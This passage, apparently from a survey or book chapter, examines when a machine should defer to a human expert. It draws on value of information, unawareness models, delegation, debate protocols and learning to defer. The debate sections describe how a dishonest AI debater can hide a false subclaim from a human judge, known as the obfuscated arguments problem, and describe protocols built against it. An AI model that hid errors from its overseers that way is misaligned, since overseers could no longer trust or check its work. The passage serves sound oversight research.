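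The framework also corrects a strange result about the value of information. Suppose a safe contains a secret number worth $1,000,000 to whoever learns it. The combination has 40 binary digits, and unlike the banker's safe, this one allows repeated attempts. A burglar has time to try 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. If he learns the first 20 digits, he can try every remaining combination and is sure to open the safe. Otherwise he has about one chance in a million, which is worth roughly 95 cents. Yet by the usual calculation the digits are worth nothing, because they do not make any secret number more or less likely. Halpern and Pass therefore define a *value of computational information*, which here is almost $1,000,000.

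More information still never hurts a decision-maker who can read it without effort and then switch to whichever algorithm suits it best, but it may be useless to her. In another of their examples, a player wins 100 for guessing a number between 1 and 100. An informant will tell her the number if she can find the two large prime factors of another number he sends her. In the standard model this conversation is worth 99 because she would find the factors instantly, but to a real person it may be worth nothing. A grandmaster's hint can likewise be useless to a beginner who cannot work out what it implies.

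### Thinking time as a type

A modeller can keep a private type by letting it stand for how much thinking a player does. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) assume that people search for a good action step by step and stop when they run out of steps. The number of steps is the player's *inference budget*, which is "latent" because the modeller cannot observe it and has to infer it from the player's actions.

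They mainly criticize the noisy-choice formula from the off-switch game, in which the chance of a mistake depends only on how much the options are worth. A checkmate in one move and a checkmate in six both win the game, so under that formula a player is equally likely to miss either, as long as the alternatives are equally bad. If the model gives her an inference budget, she is more likely to miss the checkmate in six because it takes longer to find.

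Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on five simulated agents in a maze that could look 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. It recovered their budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of their moves. The noisy-choice formula predicted 20% and showed no significant difference between the agents. This was an easy test, because the agents had the kind of budget the method assumes.

For chess they used human games. They trained a neural network on about 6 million moves to suggest likely moves and evaluate positions, and combined it with a search procedure that strong chess programs use. They then inferred budgets from about 75,000 moves for which they knew the players' ratings and the time limit. These are the percentages of human moves that each version predicted when they grouped players by rating:

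| Model of the player | Moves predicted |
|---|---|
| No search, only the network's suggestion | 42.06% |
| The same 100 steps of search for everyone | 43.64% |
| An inferred weight on search results compared with first impressions | 43.77% |
| An inferred number of steps | 44.17% |

The improvement in prediction is small, but the inferred budgets were larger, as one would expect, for higher-rated players, for players who faced stronger opponents, and in games with longer time limits. In a separate experiment, one person described a colour so that a partner could pick it out from three. Speakers in the least successful pairs behaved as if they never considered how the listener would interpret their words, while speakers in more successful pairs sometimes did consider it.

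A budget that grows with the opponent's strength and the time limit measures effort as well as skill. The chess model also uses the same network to evaluate positions for every player, so it cannot represent a grandmaster who searches no further than a club player but judges the resulting positions better. It must count that difference as extra steps or leave it unexplained. Models that imitate individual players can capture more of the difference, but they do not explain its source.

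The budget is private information in Harsanyi's sense, since it is an attribute of the player that others can only estimate. But the player no longer chooses the best plan given what she knows, so Good's guarantee fails. Suppose she has time to analyse only two moves and is about to analyse the two most promising, one of which wins. A friend truthfully volunteers that a third move gives check. She uses part of her budget to analyse that move instead of the winning one, finds nothing, and plays something worse.

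A modeller also may not be able to add a number for depth of reasoning to a standard type and leave the rest of game theory unchanged. Kets (2014), in *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information*, studied players who can follow a chain of beliefs only so far. Ann might have beliefs about what Bob believes, for example, but none about what Bob believes she believes. Kets proved that whichever standard types a modeller uses to represent such players, some game has an equilibrium that the real players could not be in. To get the right equilibria, the modeller also has to restrict which events each player can assign a probability to. The theorem does not settle whether the same is true of looking ahead in chess, which is a different kind of depth.

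### When the machine is the better calculator

If an expert's advantage is that she computes better than a machine, the machine loses that reason to defer once it computes better than she does. In the paperclip argument, the machine lost its reason to defer by learning what people wanted, but here it can lose that reason without learning anything from the expert. Computers overtook the best human chess players decades ago, although both had the same information about the board.

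Suppose a planner and a machine both have a complete list of the containers a ship will carry, with their weights and destinations. A loading plan that keeps the ship stable and avoids unnecessary unloading is worth 10, and a faulty plan is worth 0. The planner finds a good plan 90% of the time and the machine 70% of the time, so deferring to her is worth 9 on average and acting alone is worth 7. Engineers then install a faster processor, which raises the machine's success rate to 98%. Acting alone is now worth 9.8, although the planner has told the machine nothing and the list has not changed.

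Even the slower machine may have a better option than deferring to her. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. If the machine can reliably check plans, it can ask for hers, make its own, and use whichever one passes. If their failures are independent, both plans are faulty only 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of the time, so this approach is worth 9.7. With the faster processor it is worth 9.98, only 0.18 more than acting alone, so the machine should stop asking her if each question reduces the payoff by more than that. A machine can also check a chess player's claim that she has found a forced checkmate. Her claim that a quiet move will slowly improve her position is much harder to check, so the machine might have to rely on her judgment.

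It may also be hard for a machine to calculate whether asking an expert is worthwhile. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) notes that working out the relevant probabilities is a computation that uses resources. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) proves that computing the value of perfect information is NP-complete, even for a single decision-maker who never forgets anything, so no known method is fast in every case. A machine that asks only when it can show that asking is worthwhile may therefore ask too seldom. For large problems, a record of how often the expert's answers have been better than the machine's own may be a better guide.

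### What more computing would not supply

An expert's advantage over a machine is computational if the machine could match her with unlimited computing time and no new data. A machine could do so in chess, or in loading containers from a complete list. But the pilot would keep an advantage, because only the pilot can see the water behind the breakwater. So would a doctor who can press on a patient's abdomen when the machine has only the patient's written notes.

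Many skills fall between these cases. A radiologist and a machine may have the same X-ray, but a diagnosis of pneumonia does not follow logically from the image as checkmate follows from the rules of chess. The radiologist also relies on thousands of earlier patients and what happened to them. A machine that has not had access to similar records could not make up for them with unlimited thinking time. If it has had access, the remaining difference may be in how well each uses the same evidence, and a better algorithm could remove it. So when a pilot and a machine see the same pictures and the pilot judges better, the machine's owners need to find out whether it lacks her experience or is using its own poorly.

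A machine also does not learn what someone wants by calculating better. A chess program can find stronger moves than a father playing against his young daughter, but nothing on the board shows that he is trying to let her win. If he asks the program for advice, it should still leave the choice of move to him.

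## Judgments and options that the model did not list

Chess players of any skill level choose from the same legal moves, but experts in other fields often notice possibilities that nobody had listed. One objection to hidden types is therefore that experts generate judgments and do not just report stored ones. The objection covers three different situations. A ship's pilot may think of an action that nobody had listed, such as turning a ship by dragging an anchor. She may notice a kind of hazard that nobody had considered, such as a cable that a dredger has left across the channel. Or she may know every option and hazard in advance and still form her judgment only when she faces the case.

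### Unsure of a cable, or unaware of cables

A machine that is unsure whether there is a cable in the channel has considered the possibility, while a machine that is *unaware* of the cable has not. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a doctor in the 1940s who was unaware of AIDS. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know, but nobody asked and the possibility never occurred to her.

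Dekel and colleagues place three conditions on unawareness:

- Someone who is unaware of a possibility does not know that it holds, and does not know that she does not know this.
- Nobody knows that she is unaware of a particular possibility.
- Someone who is unaware of a possibility is also unaware of being unaware of it.

They then add one part of logical omniscience, that an agent knows whatever is true in every state. Suppose the machine is unaware of the cable. By the third condition, it is unaware of being unaware of the cable. By the first condition, it then does not know that it does not know that it is unaware of the cable. But by the second condition, the machine does not know in any state that it is unaware of the cable, so by the added assumption it must know that it does not know this, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for any other possibility, so the agent in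 a standard model is never unaware of anything.

It hardly helps to assume only that someone who is aware of cables knows trivial truths about them, such as "if there is a cable, there is a cable". Dekel and colleagues proved that, under this weaker assumption, an agent who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

Their example is Sherlock Holmes's companion, Dr Watson. The dog barks if a man breaks in, and the cat howls if a strange dog does. Watson understands either noise, but he does not see what silence means:

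| What happened | What Watson hears | What he considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| A man broke in | Barking | A man |
| A dog broke in | Howling | A dog |
| Nobody came | Nothing | A man, a dog or nobody |

On a quiet night, Watson does not know that a man broke in. He also does not know that he does not know it, because he has not ruled out the state in which he would know it. He therefore seems unaware of a human intruder. But the model also implies that he knows he does not know that he is unaware of one, and he could not have that thought without thinking of an intruder.

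Dekel and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that states are used both as the modeller's descriptions of how the world might be and as the agent's. If the machine has never thought of cables, its own states should not specify whether a cable exists.

Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, reply that the proof needs the three conditions to hold in every state, including states that the modeller includes only to describe what the agent considers possible. If the conditions have to hold only in states that represent real situations, a standard model with three states can contain an unaware agent, so the theorem is narrower than its title suggests. They also prove another impossibility result, but it requires that anyone aware of two things together is aware of each separately, which they doubt for some kinds of awareness.

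They also distinguish failing to attend to something from lacking the concepts to think of it. This distinction can help the machine's owners choose a fix. A reminder may be enough if the machine has cables on its charts and overlooked this one, but someone has to change the software if it cannot represent a cable.

### Letting the list grow

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, changed the model so that it can represent unawareness. They use several sets of states, some more detailed than others. In the harbour, a detailed set might have four states, which differ in whether the wind is strong and whether there is a cable. A simpler set has two states, which differ only in whether the wind is strong. The pilot reasons with the four states and the machine with the two, in which a cable is neither present nor absent. The machine can then know about the wind while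 being unaware of the cable, and the pilot can work out what the machine will do. Belardinelli and Schipper (2024) explain in *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures* that such an agent has limited perception but reasons perfectly about whatever it perceives.

When the pilot mentions the cable, the machine moves to the detailed set and needs new probabilities. Bayes' rule cannot supply them, since it only redistributes probability among possibilities the machine already had. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called *reverse Bayesianism*, which keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) writes it as

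π₁(E)/π₁(F) = π₀(E)/π₀(F),

where E and F are events the agent could already describe, and π₀ and π₁ are her probabilities before and after.

Suppose the machine assigned a turn a 0.9 chance of going well and a 0.1 chance of failing because of the wind. With payoffs of 10 and −10, attempting it was worth 8. If the machine now assigns a 0.2 chance to the cable ruining the turn, the other probabilities shrink to 0.72 and 0.08, still in a nine-to-one ratio, and the attempt is worth 4.4. If it assigns the cable a 0.5 chance, the attempt is worth −1 and the ship should stop. The rule does not determine the cable's probability, so the machine may need the pilot's estimate as well as her idea.

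When someone mentions a new possibility, that can also be evidence about the possibilities already listed. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) studies a buyer who is unaware of some of the costs a contractor might have, so the missing items are types. If the buyer is unaware only of high costs, every high-cost contractor tells her about them, because otherwise she would offer nothing worth accepting. If she is unaware only of low costs, nobody tells her. The buyer has to consider why a contractor spoke, so Francetich and Schipper apply the rule only to types that his speaking does not rule out. A pilot who shares the machine's payoff has no such reason to hide how good she is.

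### Deferring to someone with a longer list

In the off-switch game, the human can only allow or stop what the machine proposes, even if a machine that is unaware of the anchor manoeuvre defers. Suppose the proposed turn is worth −10, doing nothing 0, and dragging the anchor 8. A pilot who can only veto the turn gets 0, but could get 8 by taking control of the ship and dragging the anchor. The machine therefore has to give the human more than a veto to benefit from options it has not thought of.

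Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, point out that an expert's freedom can be limited by listing either the actions she may take or the actions she may not. The two methods are equivalent if the list of possible actions is complete. Otherwise, listing the permitted actions excludes the anchor, while listing the forbidden ones allows the anchor along with any harmful action nobody thought of. Auster and Pavoni also consider a compromise, in which the expert can later propose a new action for the other party to accept or reject. They give conditions under which this always benefits the less aware party. It would suit the pilot if there is time to propose the anchor and the machine can evaluate the idea once it is proposed.

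An expert with different aims may reveal options selectively. Auster and Pavoni also surveyed about 1,400 retail investors in Italy, and found that less knowledgeable customers reported menus with fewer products, which they saw as more extreme. Piermont (2023), in *Iterated Revelation*, shows how a promise can help. In his example, an investor who has not thought about exchange rates picks an asset worth 3 to him and 2 to his broker. If she explained exchange rates, he would switch to a plan worth 5 to him and 1 to her, so she keeps quiet. But if he first promises to keep the original asset unless she agrees to replace it, the best plan he can offer is worth 4 to him and 3 to her, and she explains. (The paper prints a different plan here, but these figures follow from its payoffs.)

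Unawareness can also lead to too much deference. *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies* (Lei and Zhao, 2021) models an investor who has never considered a boom. She lets her adviser choose very aggressive investments because she sees no circumstances in which he would want them. A machine could likewise give a pilot too much freedom if it had not thought of the situations in which she does badly.

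### Verdicts that form on the spot

Suppose a ship loses power and the pilot can steer it only into an empty pier or onto a mudbank where seals breed. She knows both options and what each would damage. An assistance game assumes that how much she values each outcome was drawn at random at the start, and that she has observed the result. But she may not rank the two outcomes until she has to choose.

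*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews a good deal of evidence from psychology and economics that people form some preferences this way. People look more favourably on a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the probabilities are identical. Their preferences also depend on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or price them. After choosing, people often come to value the chosen option more, especially if their first preference was weak. People may still have something stable underneath, and Kanwal and Tran describe abstract values as fairly persistent.

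Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and sometimes have values that they cannot easily trade off against each other. A model that infers one fixed reward from a person's choices assumes that her preferences are complete and do not depend on time or context. The paper proposes that the people an AI assistant affects should negotiate standards for a good assistant, and that the assistant should follow those standards instead of trying to match one person's preferences.

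If the pilot forms her preference at the scene, the answer she gave the machine last year is a poor substitute for it. This gives the machine a reason to defer to her now, when she can see the pier and the mudbank. But the machine also chooses how to word the question, which may partly determine the answer it then follows. It should at least describe both outcomes in the same terms.

### Facts that only a conversation brings out

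A verdict may also depend on a fact that the machine's designers did not tell it to collect. *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) quotes the surgeon Atul Gawande, who observes that a formula may predict well whether people will go to a movie, but someone who knows that a person has a broken leg will predict better. The paper compares an algorithm that takes the same inputs for everyone with a human who can learn different facts about each patient.

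In their model, a patient has *n* yes-or-no characteristics, and an unknown function of these determines how ill he is. (They call his condition his "type", so "type" here does not mean the doctor's skill.) Both evaluators see standard facts such as laboratory results. The algorithm also sees a large, fixed share of the other facts. The human sees a smaller share, but they assume, in the human's favor, that these are the facts that help the patient most. The *value of context* is how much the patient gains when the human sees these extra facts rather than only the standard ones.

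The value of context can be large. For example, dizziness may mean something different in a patient who is fasting. But Iakovlev and Liang's main theorem is that the *expected* value falls to zero as *n* grows, provided that the patient has no idea which nonstandard facts matter or in which direction, and that his condition does not become more predictable just because there are more facts.

For example, suppose there are 20 nonstandard facts, and a coin toss for each of the 2²⁰ combinations has settled whether a patient with those facts scores +1 or −1. The human can learn at most two facts, so she has 211 choices of which facts to learn. After learning two, she must still average over the 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations of the rest. That average is typically about 1/512 from zero, and even the highest of the 211 averages will on average be below 0.01. As *n* grows, the averages shrink towards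 zero fast enough to outweigh the rapid growth in the number of choices.

A patient who wants an accurate diagnosis should therefore prefer the algorithm once the number of facts, *n*, is large enough. If the human sees 10% of the facts and the algorithm 90%, 14 facts are enough under mild conditions on the payoff. Someone who dislikes risk and whose salary will equal his evaluation should prefer the human, because the human's evaluation varies less.

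The theorem can fail if only a few facts matter, or if people know which unusual facts matter. For example, a patient who lived near Chernobyl in 1986 knows to tell a thyroid doctor so. The theorem already accounts for the human's skill at picking facts, because it lets her pick the best ones. But it assumes a world so irregular that a few facts rarely reveal much. That may be true of a scan whose useful features nobody can name, where the theorem counts against deferring, but it is a poor description of a harbour where one cable can make a decisive difference. The model also includes only facts that the modeller listed, so the theorem does not cover hazards that nobody has thought of.

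Current language models can read whatever anyone tells them, including that someone has a broken leg, so their inputs are not fixed in this sense, but they don't always use that context. In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026), adding a sentence of context about a product changed people's ratings of its creativity but hardly changed the models'. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that an explanation of the request consistently helped models judge its safety on one set of prompts but made no significant difference on another.

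### A disposition fixed in advance

A defender of types can answer the objection by expanding the type to include dispositions. Before she boards, the pilot may already be disposed to give a particular verdict in each circumstance, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. She may have this disposition even if no one, including her, could say what the verdict will be. If she does, chance has settled her type before play begins, as the theory requires, even though the verdict is new to whoever hears it.

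This works for verdicts that form on the spot, even when they depend on wording. Suppose a patient chooses surgery if his doctor quotes survival rates and radiotherapy if she quotes death rates. With two treatments and two wordings, there are four possible dispositions, and he has one of them. But his type now describes how he would answer under each wording, rather than what he wants, and knowing it doesn't settle which of his two answers a machine should respect.

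The answer is much weaker for new actions and hazards. Like a judgment rule, a disposition links circumstances to outputs, and the modeller must list both. If dragging the anchor is not among the outputs, no disposition on the list can produce it. If the listed circumstances don't include whether there is a cable, every disposition gives the same output with or without one. A modeller who learns about the anchor afterwards can add it and say that the pilot had the disposition all along. That may be true, but it doesn't help a machine that had to decide earlier. A standard game would also assume that the machine knew the longer list.

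A modeller also cannot always avoid the problem by including extra types as a precaution. In *The Context of the Game*, Friedenberg and Meier (2008) show that adding types the players have already ruled out can change the predictions for the original types. An equilibrium of the smaller model may have no counterpart in the larger one, and the larger one may have no equilibrium at all.

### Leaving room for "something else"

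A machine can instead include a single state, "something else", for everything it has not listed. Dekel and colleagues accept that a person may know she is unaware of something, as long as she does not know what it is.

Including a state for "something else" can be enough to justify deferring. Suppose acting is worth 3 and deferring is worth 2 if the machine's list is complete, because asking the pilot causes a delay. If something else is present, acting is worth −20 on average and deferring is worth 0. If the probability of something else is *s*, acting is worth 3 − 23*s* on average and deferring is worth 2 − 2*s*. The machine should defer if *s* is above 1/21, or about 5%, even though it cannot name the danger. If the pilot then names a cable, the machine can move some of the probability from "something else" to the cable and leave its other probabilities unchanged, which satisfies Karni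 and Vierø's rule for the hazards already on its list.

But the machine cannot work out *s* by examining a state that has no details. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) describes later work by Karni and Vierø that extends their approach to people who expect to become aware of new things. For a ship, the most practical guide to *s* is probably how often past passages involved something unlisted. The machine also cannot make a specific plan for "something else", as it could for a cable.

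The decision also depends on how well the pilot copes with surprises. If she too would lose 20 when something else is present, deferring is worth 2 − 22*s*. This is less than the value of acting for every *s* below 1, so the machine has no reason to defer, however likely it considers a surprise. Her record on ordinary passages does not establish how well she would cope, and her record on surprises will usually be short.

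## Treating the human as an oracle to be queried

A machine can also use a pilot's judgment without a description of what she knows. Computer scientists call a source of answers an *oracle* if their model leaves out how it produces them. The machine asks a question, incurs a penalty for asking and gets an answer. The model is the same whether the pilot remembered a fact, relied on a practised eye or formed a verdict on the spot.

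Oracles and hidden types differ on four points:

| | Hidden type | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed in advance | The possible types and their probabilities | Which questions she can answer, and the cost of each |
| Learned from an answer | New probabilities for all the types, and so for her other verdicts | Her answer to that question |
| Counted | The uncertainty that remains | The questions asked |
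| Asking stops when | Another answer is worth less than it costs | The budget runs out, or the procedure needs no more answers |

If the pilot calls a turn in strong wind unsafe, a machine that models her as having a type updates its estimate of that type, which may change the verdict it predicts for a turn in light wind. A machine that treats her as an oracle records only her answer about the turn in strong wind.

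### Checking one step out of a thousand

In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to train AI on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras treat human judgment as an oracle and work out how often a debate has to consult it.

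One of their examples is a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. The plan is to search for studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, and analyse the rest. Whether a flaw is clear is a matter of judgment, so it is a question for the oracle. If the review takes T steps, checking all of them might take nearly T human answers. The debate needs far fewer:

1. The first system writes out every step and its result.
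2. The second system accepts the record or points to one step that it considers wrong.
3. A simple program called the verifier checks only that step, and asks the human if it requires judgment. The first system wins if the step is right.

A wrong record must contain at least one wrong step, which an honest second system can find and point to, while a correct record contains none. The number of human answers therefore stays constant however long the task is. The honest system's work grows only slightly faster than T, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. For a passage plan that involves 1,000 of a pilot's judgments, at the earlier cost of 0.5 per question, a full check would cost 500, while this check needs one question and would cost 0.5.

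People do not always agree about flaws, so in another version the first system must state a probability, such as a three-quarters chance that a person would call a study flawed. If its opponent objects, the verifier asks many people and checks whether the share who call the study flawed is close to three quarters. Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long task, so the number of questions grows with K², where K limits how sensitive the conclusion is to them. If no answer's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the conclusion's probability changes by less than K points. The method saves questions only if K is well below the square root of T. With K equal to 1, the number of questions is constant but large. The printed protocol would collect about 20 million answers on the disputed step, although a machine-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

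The result also depends on what is counted. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count every bit the judge has to read, including the bits that identify the disputed step. They prove that for a computation with m elementary logical operations, the judge needs to read at most log₂ m + 3 bits, which is 23 for about a million operations.

Neither count includes the training needed to teach the two systems to predict human answers. Both must already do this well, from earlier training or from practice debates, because otherwise the second system could not tell which step a person would reject. The theorems also treat the oracle's answers as correct by definition, so they give no reason to think that the human judges better than a machine. After training, the 2023 procedure does not consult a person, and the first system's answer stands unless the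 second finds a flaw. During training, the human settles only one disputed step. Debate is a way to manage with few human answers, and it does not support leaving the decision to a person.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Writing out every step of a very long argument may be impractical. The systems can instead split a claim into a few subclaims, choose one, split that, and continue until a person can judge what remains. But a dishonest system can then hide its error. Suppose it claims that a huge number is prime, when the number is the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both systems can use a fast test to learn that the number is not prime, but no known method would let either find the false subclaim in a reasonable time. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

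*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two systems different jobs. The *prover* splits the claim into subclaims. The *estimator* gives the probability that each subclaim is true, but does not have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim, and the prover also earns a reward for predicting how the estimator's new probabilities will conflict with the old ones. A human answer settles the bet only in the last round.

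In the example of the prime, the estimator can give each of the ten subclaims a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, for an average of zero. It can profit only if it can tell where the estimator is wrong. The paper proves that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can keep such profits as small as it likes. (An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error, which the current version corrects.)

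The disadvantage is that an honest prover needs a *stable* argument, one that small errors in the subclaims cannot easily overturn. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most of them do is stable with ρ = 4. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has ρ = 10. The honest prover's guaranteed reward shrinks as ρ grows, and with an unstable argument it may lose even though it is right. The procedure therefore rejects some true claims, which is the safer kind of mistake. The bound on the estimator's work also includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, or about a billion for ten, so each split has to be small.

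### Passing a case to the pilot

*Learning to defer* is a branch of machine learning in which a system decides case by case whether to answer or to pass the case to a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, describe such a system with two functions. The *classifier* h gives the machine's own answer, h(x), to a case x. The *rejector* r is 1 if the system passes the case on and 0 if it does not. If y is the right answer, m is the expert's answer and c is the cost of asking, the system tries to minimise

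L(h, r) = E[(1 − r(x)) × 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) × (1{m ≠ y} + c)].

Here 1{…} equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The first term counts the machine's mistakes on the cases it keeps, and the second counts the expert's mistakes on the cases she receives, plus the cost of asking her. With several experts, each can have a separate fee, as in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026). It follows that the system should pass a case on if

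P(m = y | x) − c > P(h(x) = y | x),

or in other words, if the expert's chance of being right exceeds the machine's by more than the cost of asking.

Suppose that 80% of manoeuvres take place in calm weather, where the machine is right 95% of the time and the pilot 90%. In gales, the machine is right 60% of the time and the pilot 85%. If a question costs a twentieth as much as a mistake, the average losses per 100 manoeuvres are:

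| Policy | Mistakes | Cost of asking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Always ask | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| Ask only in gales | 7 | 1 | 8 |

The system learns when to ask from a log of past cases that records the right answer and the expert's answer to each, so it does not need to be told these percentages. Minimising L directly is too hard computationally, so Mozannar and Sontag train the system on a smoother formula and prove that the best solution to it makes the same decisions as the best solution to L. Collecting the log can be expensive. In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) design ways to choose cases so that the expert has to answer as few as possible.

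Learning both functions together also lets the machine specialise. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's examples, the data contain two groups, and a simple classifier cannot fit both. The expert does very well on the larger group. A classifier trained without regard to her would be fitted to everyone and do badly on both groups, but one trained to account for her can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to her.

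Learning to defer also handles a case that the partially observable off-switch game could not. The pilot judged the same pictures better than the machine did, but the theorem about redundant observations implied that the machine never needed to ask her. A learning-to-defer system would compare their records and pass the manoeuvres to her as long as her better judgement outweighed the drawbacks of asking. The theorem's conclusion holds only if the machine has the best possible classifier, which is right at least as often as the pilot if her verdict depends only on the pictures. Real machines have limited data and models, so measuring their results is a better guide to deferring than comparing what each party can see.

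### A type large enough to do the same work

A pilot modelled as an oracle follows a judgment rule if she always gives the same answer to the same question. A modeller can treat that rule as her type by supposing that chance draws it from all the possible rules before play begins, and that only she observes which one was drawn. If her answers vary, the rule can instead give a probability for each answer, as Irving does for human judges in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. The oracle model and the type model can represent the same pilots.

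But this type is enormous, because ten yes-or-no features give, as before, 1,024 cases and 2^1,024 possible rules. If all the rules are equally likely, the pilot's answers about k cases give the machine no information about the other 1,024 − k. Exactly half of the rules that fit her answers so far allow the manoeuvre in any given case the machine has not asked about, so even after 1,023 answers it can only guess the last one.

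The machine can ask fewer questions if it assumes some structure in the pilot's verdicts. Suppose each feature is a warning sign, and she allows a manoeuvre if the number of signs is within some limit. There are only 12 rules of this kind, from "never allow" to "always allow". If the machine first asks about a case with five signs, her answer eliminates half of them, and it needs at most three more questions to identify her rule. At 0.5 per question, the total for learning all her verdicts is at most 2, instead of 512.

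A weaker assumption also reduces the number of answers the machine needs. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies people who hand decisions to machines, and groups together the cases that a person cannot tell apart. If the pilot can see only six of the ten features and her verdicts are consistent, she will give the same verdict in all 16 cases that share those six. The machine then needs 64 answers instead of 1,024.

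Results on learning from queries depend on structure in the same way. Freund, Seung and colleagues note that a learner that can choose its questions can learn some kinds of function that it could not learn from random examples, but that each such result is specific to one class of functions. The theorems about asking a mentor for help likewise required the mentor's rule to come from a limited class.

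Structure also determines whether a verifier can check a long task with one AI system instead of two debaters. In general it cannot, because if the result depends on every human answer and the answers follow no pattern, the verifier has to check them all. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that one system is enough if the result would stay the same with a small share of wrong answers, or if the oracle follows a simple enough algebraic formula. For the first condition, suppose a result can change only if more than 10% of the answers are wrong. If that many are wrong, a random check of 44 answers has about a 99% chance of finding at least one mistake.

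The choice between a type and an oracle therefore affects deference only through the structure the modeller assumes and the penalty for asking a question. A machine that assumes no structure has to ask about every new case, while one that assumes the pilot has a limit on the number of warning signs stops after four questions. If the pilot also cares which signs are present, the second machine stops too soon. It would have made the same mistake with a type that included only those 12 rules.

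### Answers that depend on the asking

Both uses of the oracle assume that asking a question does not change how well the person answers. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that it can. It first showed that learning-to-defer systems tend to hand people the kinds of cases that were rare in training. In a set of chest X-rays, about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. Systems that handed over a tenth of all cases handed over 38% to 48% of the cases with a collapsed lung.

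They then asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. When half the galaxies were smooth, people classified 72% of the smooth ones correctly. When nine in ten were smooth, they classified only 62% of the smooth ones correctly, although the pictures came from the same pool. People seem to have distrusted long runs of the same answer and wrongly switched, though the evidence for this explanation is exploratory.

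The formula for L assumes that the expert's accuracy on a case does not depend on which other cases she receives. Suppose a machine classifies 67% of smooth galaxies correctly and has a log in which people classify 72% correctly. It passes all the smooth galaxies to people, who now see little else, and their accuracy falls to 62%. Deferring has made the results worse, even though the log was accurate when it was recorded. The machine's designers could mix in other galaxies or warn people that the mixture may be uneven.

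Accuracy also changes with time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Its system considers whether the expert's most recent answers were right, and it did better than standard methods in tests with simulated experts. It learns about the expert's accuracy only from the cases it passes to her, so if it stops passing her cases, it may not detect that her accuracy has recovered. Tracking her condition also gives her a hidden type again, though a small one that changes during the day.

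If answering questions tires the expert, each question can also make her later answers less accurate. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models an expert whose accuracy depends on how many cases she has already handled. Suppose a pilot is right 90% of the time on her first 20 cases and 75% after that. The machine is right 80% of the time on the morning's 20 manoeuvres and 60% on the afternoon's 20. If the machine passes her everything, she gets two more right than it would in the morning and three more in the afternoon, for a total of five. If it saves her for the afternoon, she gets six more right. A rule that considers one case at a time would use her too early, because she is more accurate than the machine in the morning too.

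Wording can influence an answer too. Pesenti and colleagues describe earlier work in which showing people the machine's prediction pulled their answers towards it. Asking more people removes random error, but not an error they share. If a misleading question makes 60% of people give the wrong answer, asking a thousand of them will almost certainly produce a wrong majority. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that human evaluators' biases can cause such systematic errors when they check the work of more capable AI.

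A learning algorithm may also generate queries that people cannot answer well. In 1992, Lang and Baum reported trying to teach a neural network to read handwritten digits by letting it generate its own queries. Some were blurs halfway between a 5 and a 7, which people could not label reliably. Similarly, a ship's pilot may be excellent on the manoeuvres that ships actually attempt, but no better than anyone else on the strange ones that would be most informative to a machine.

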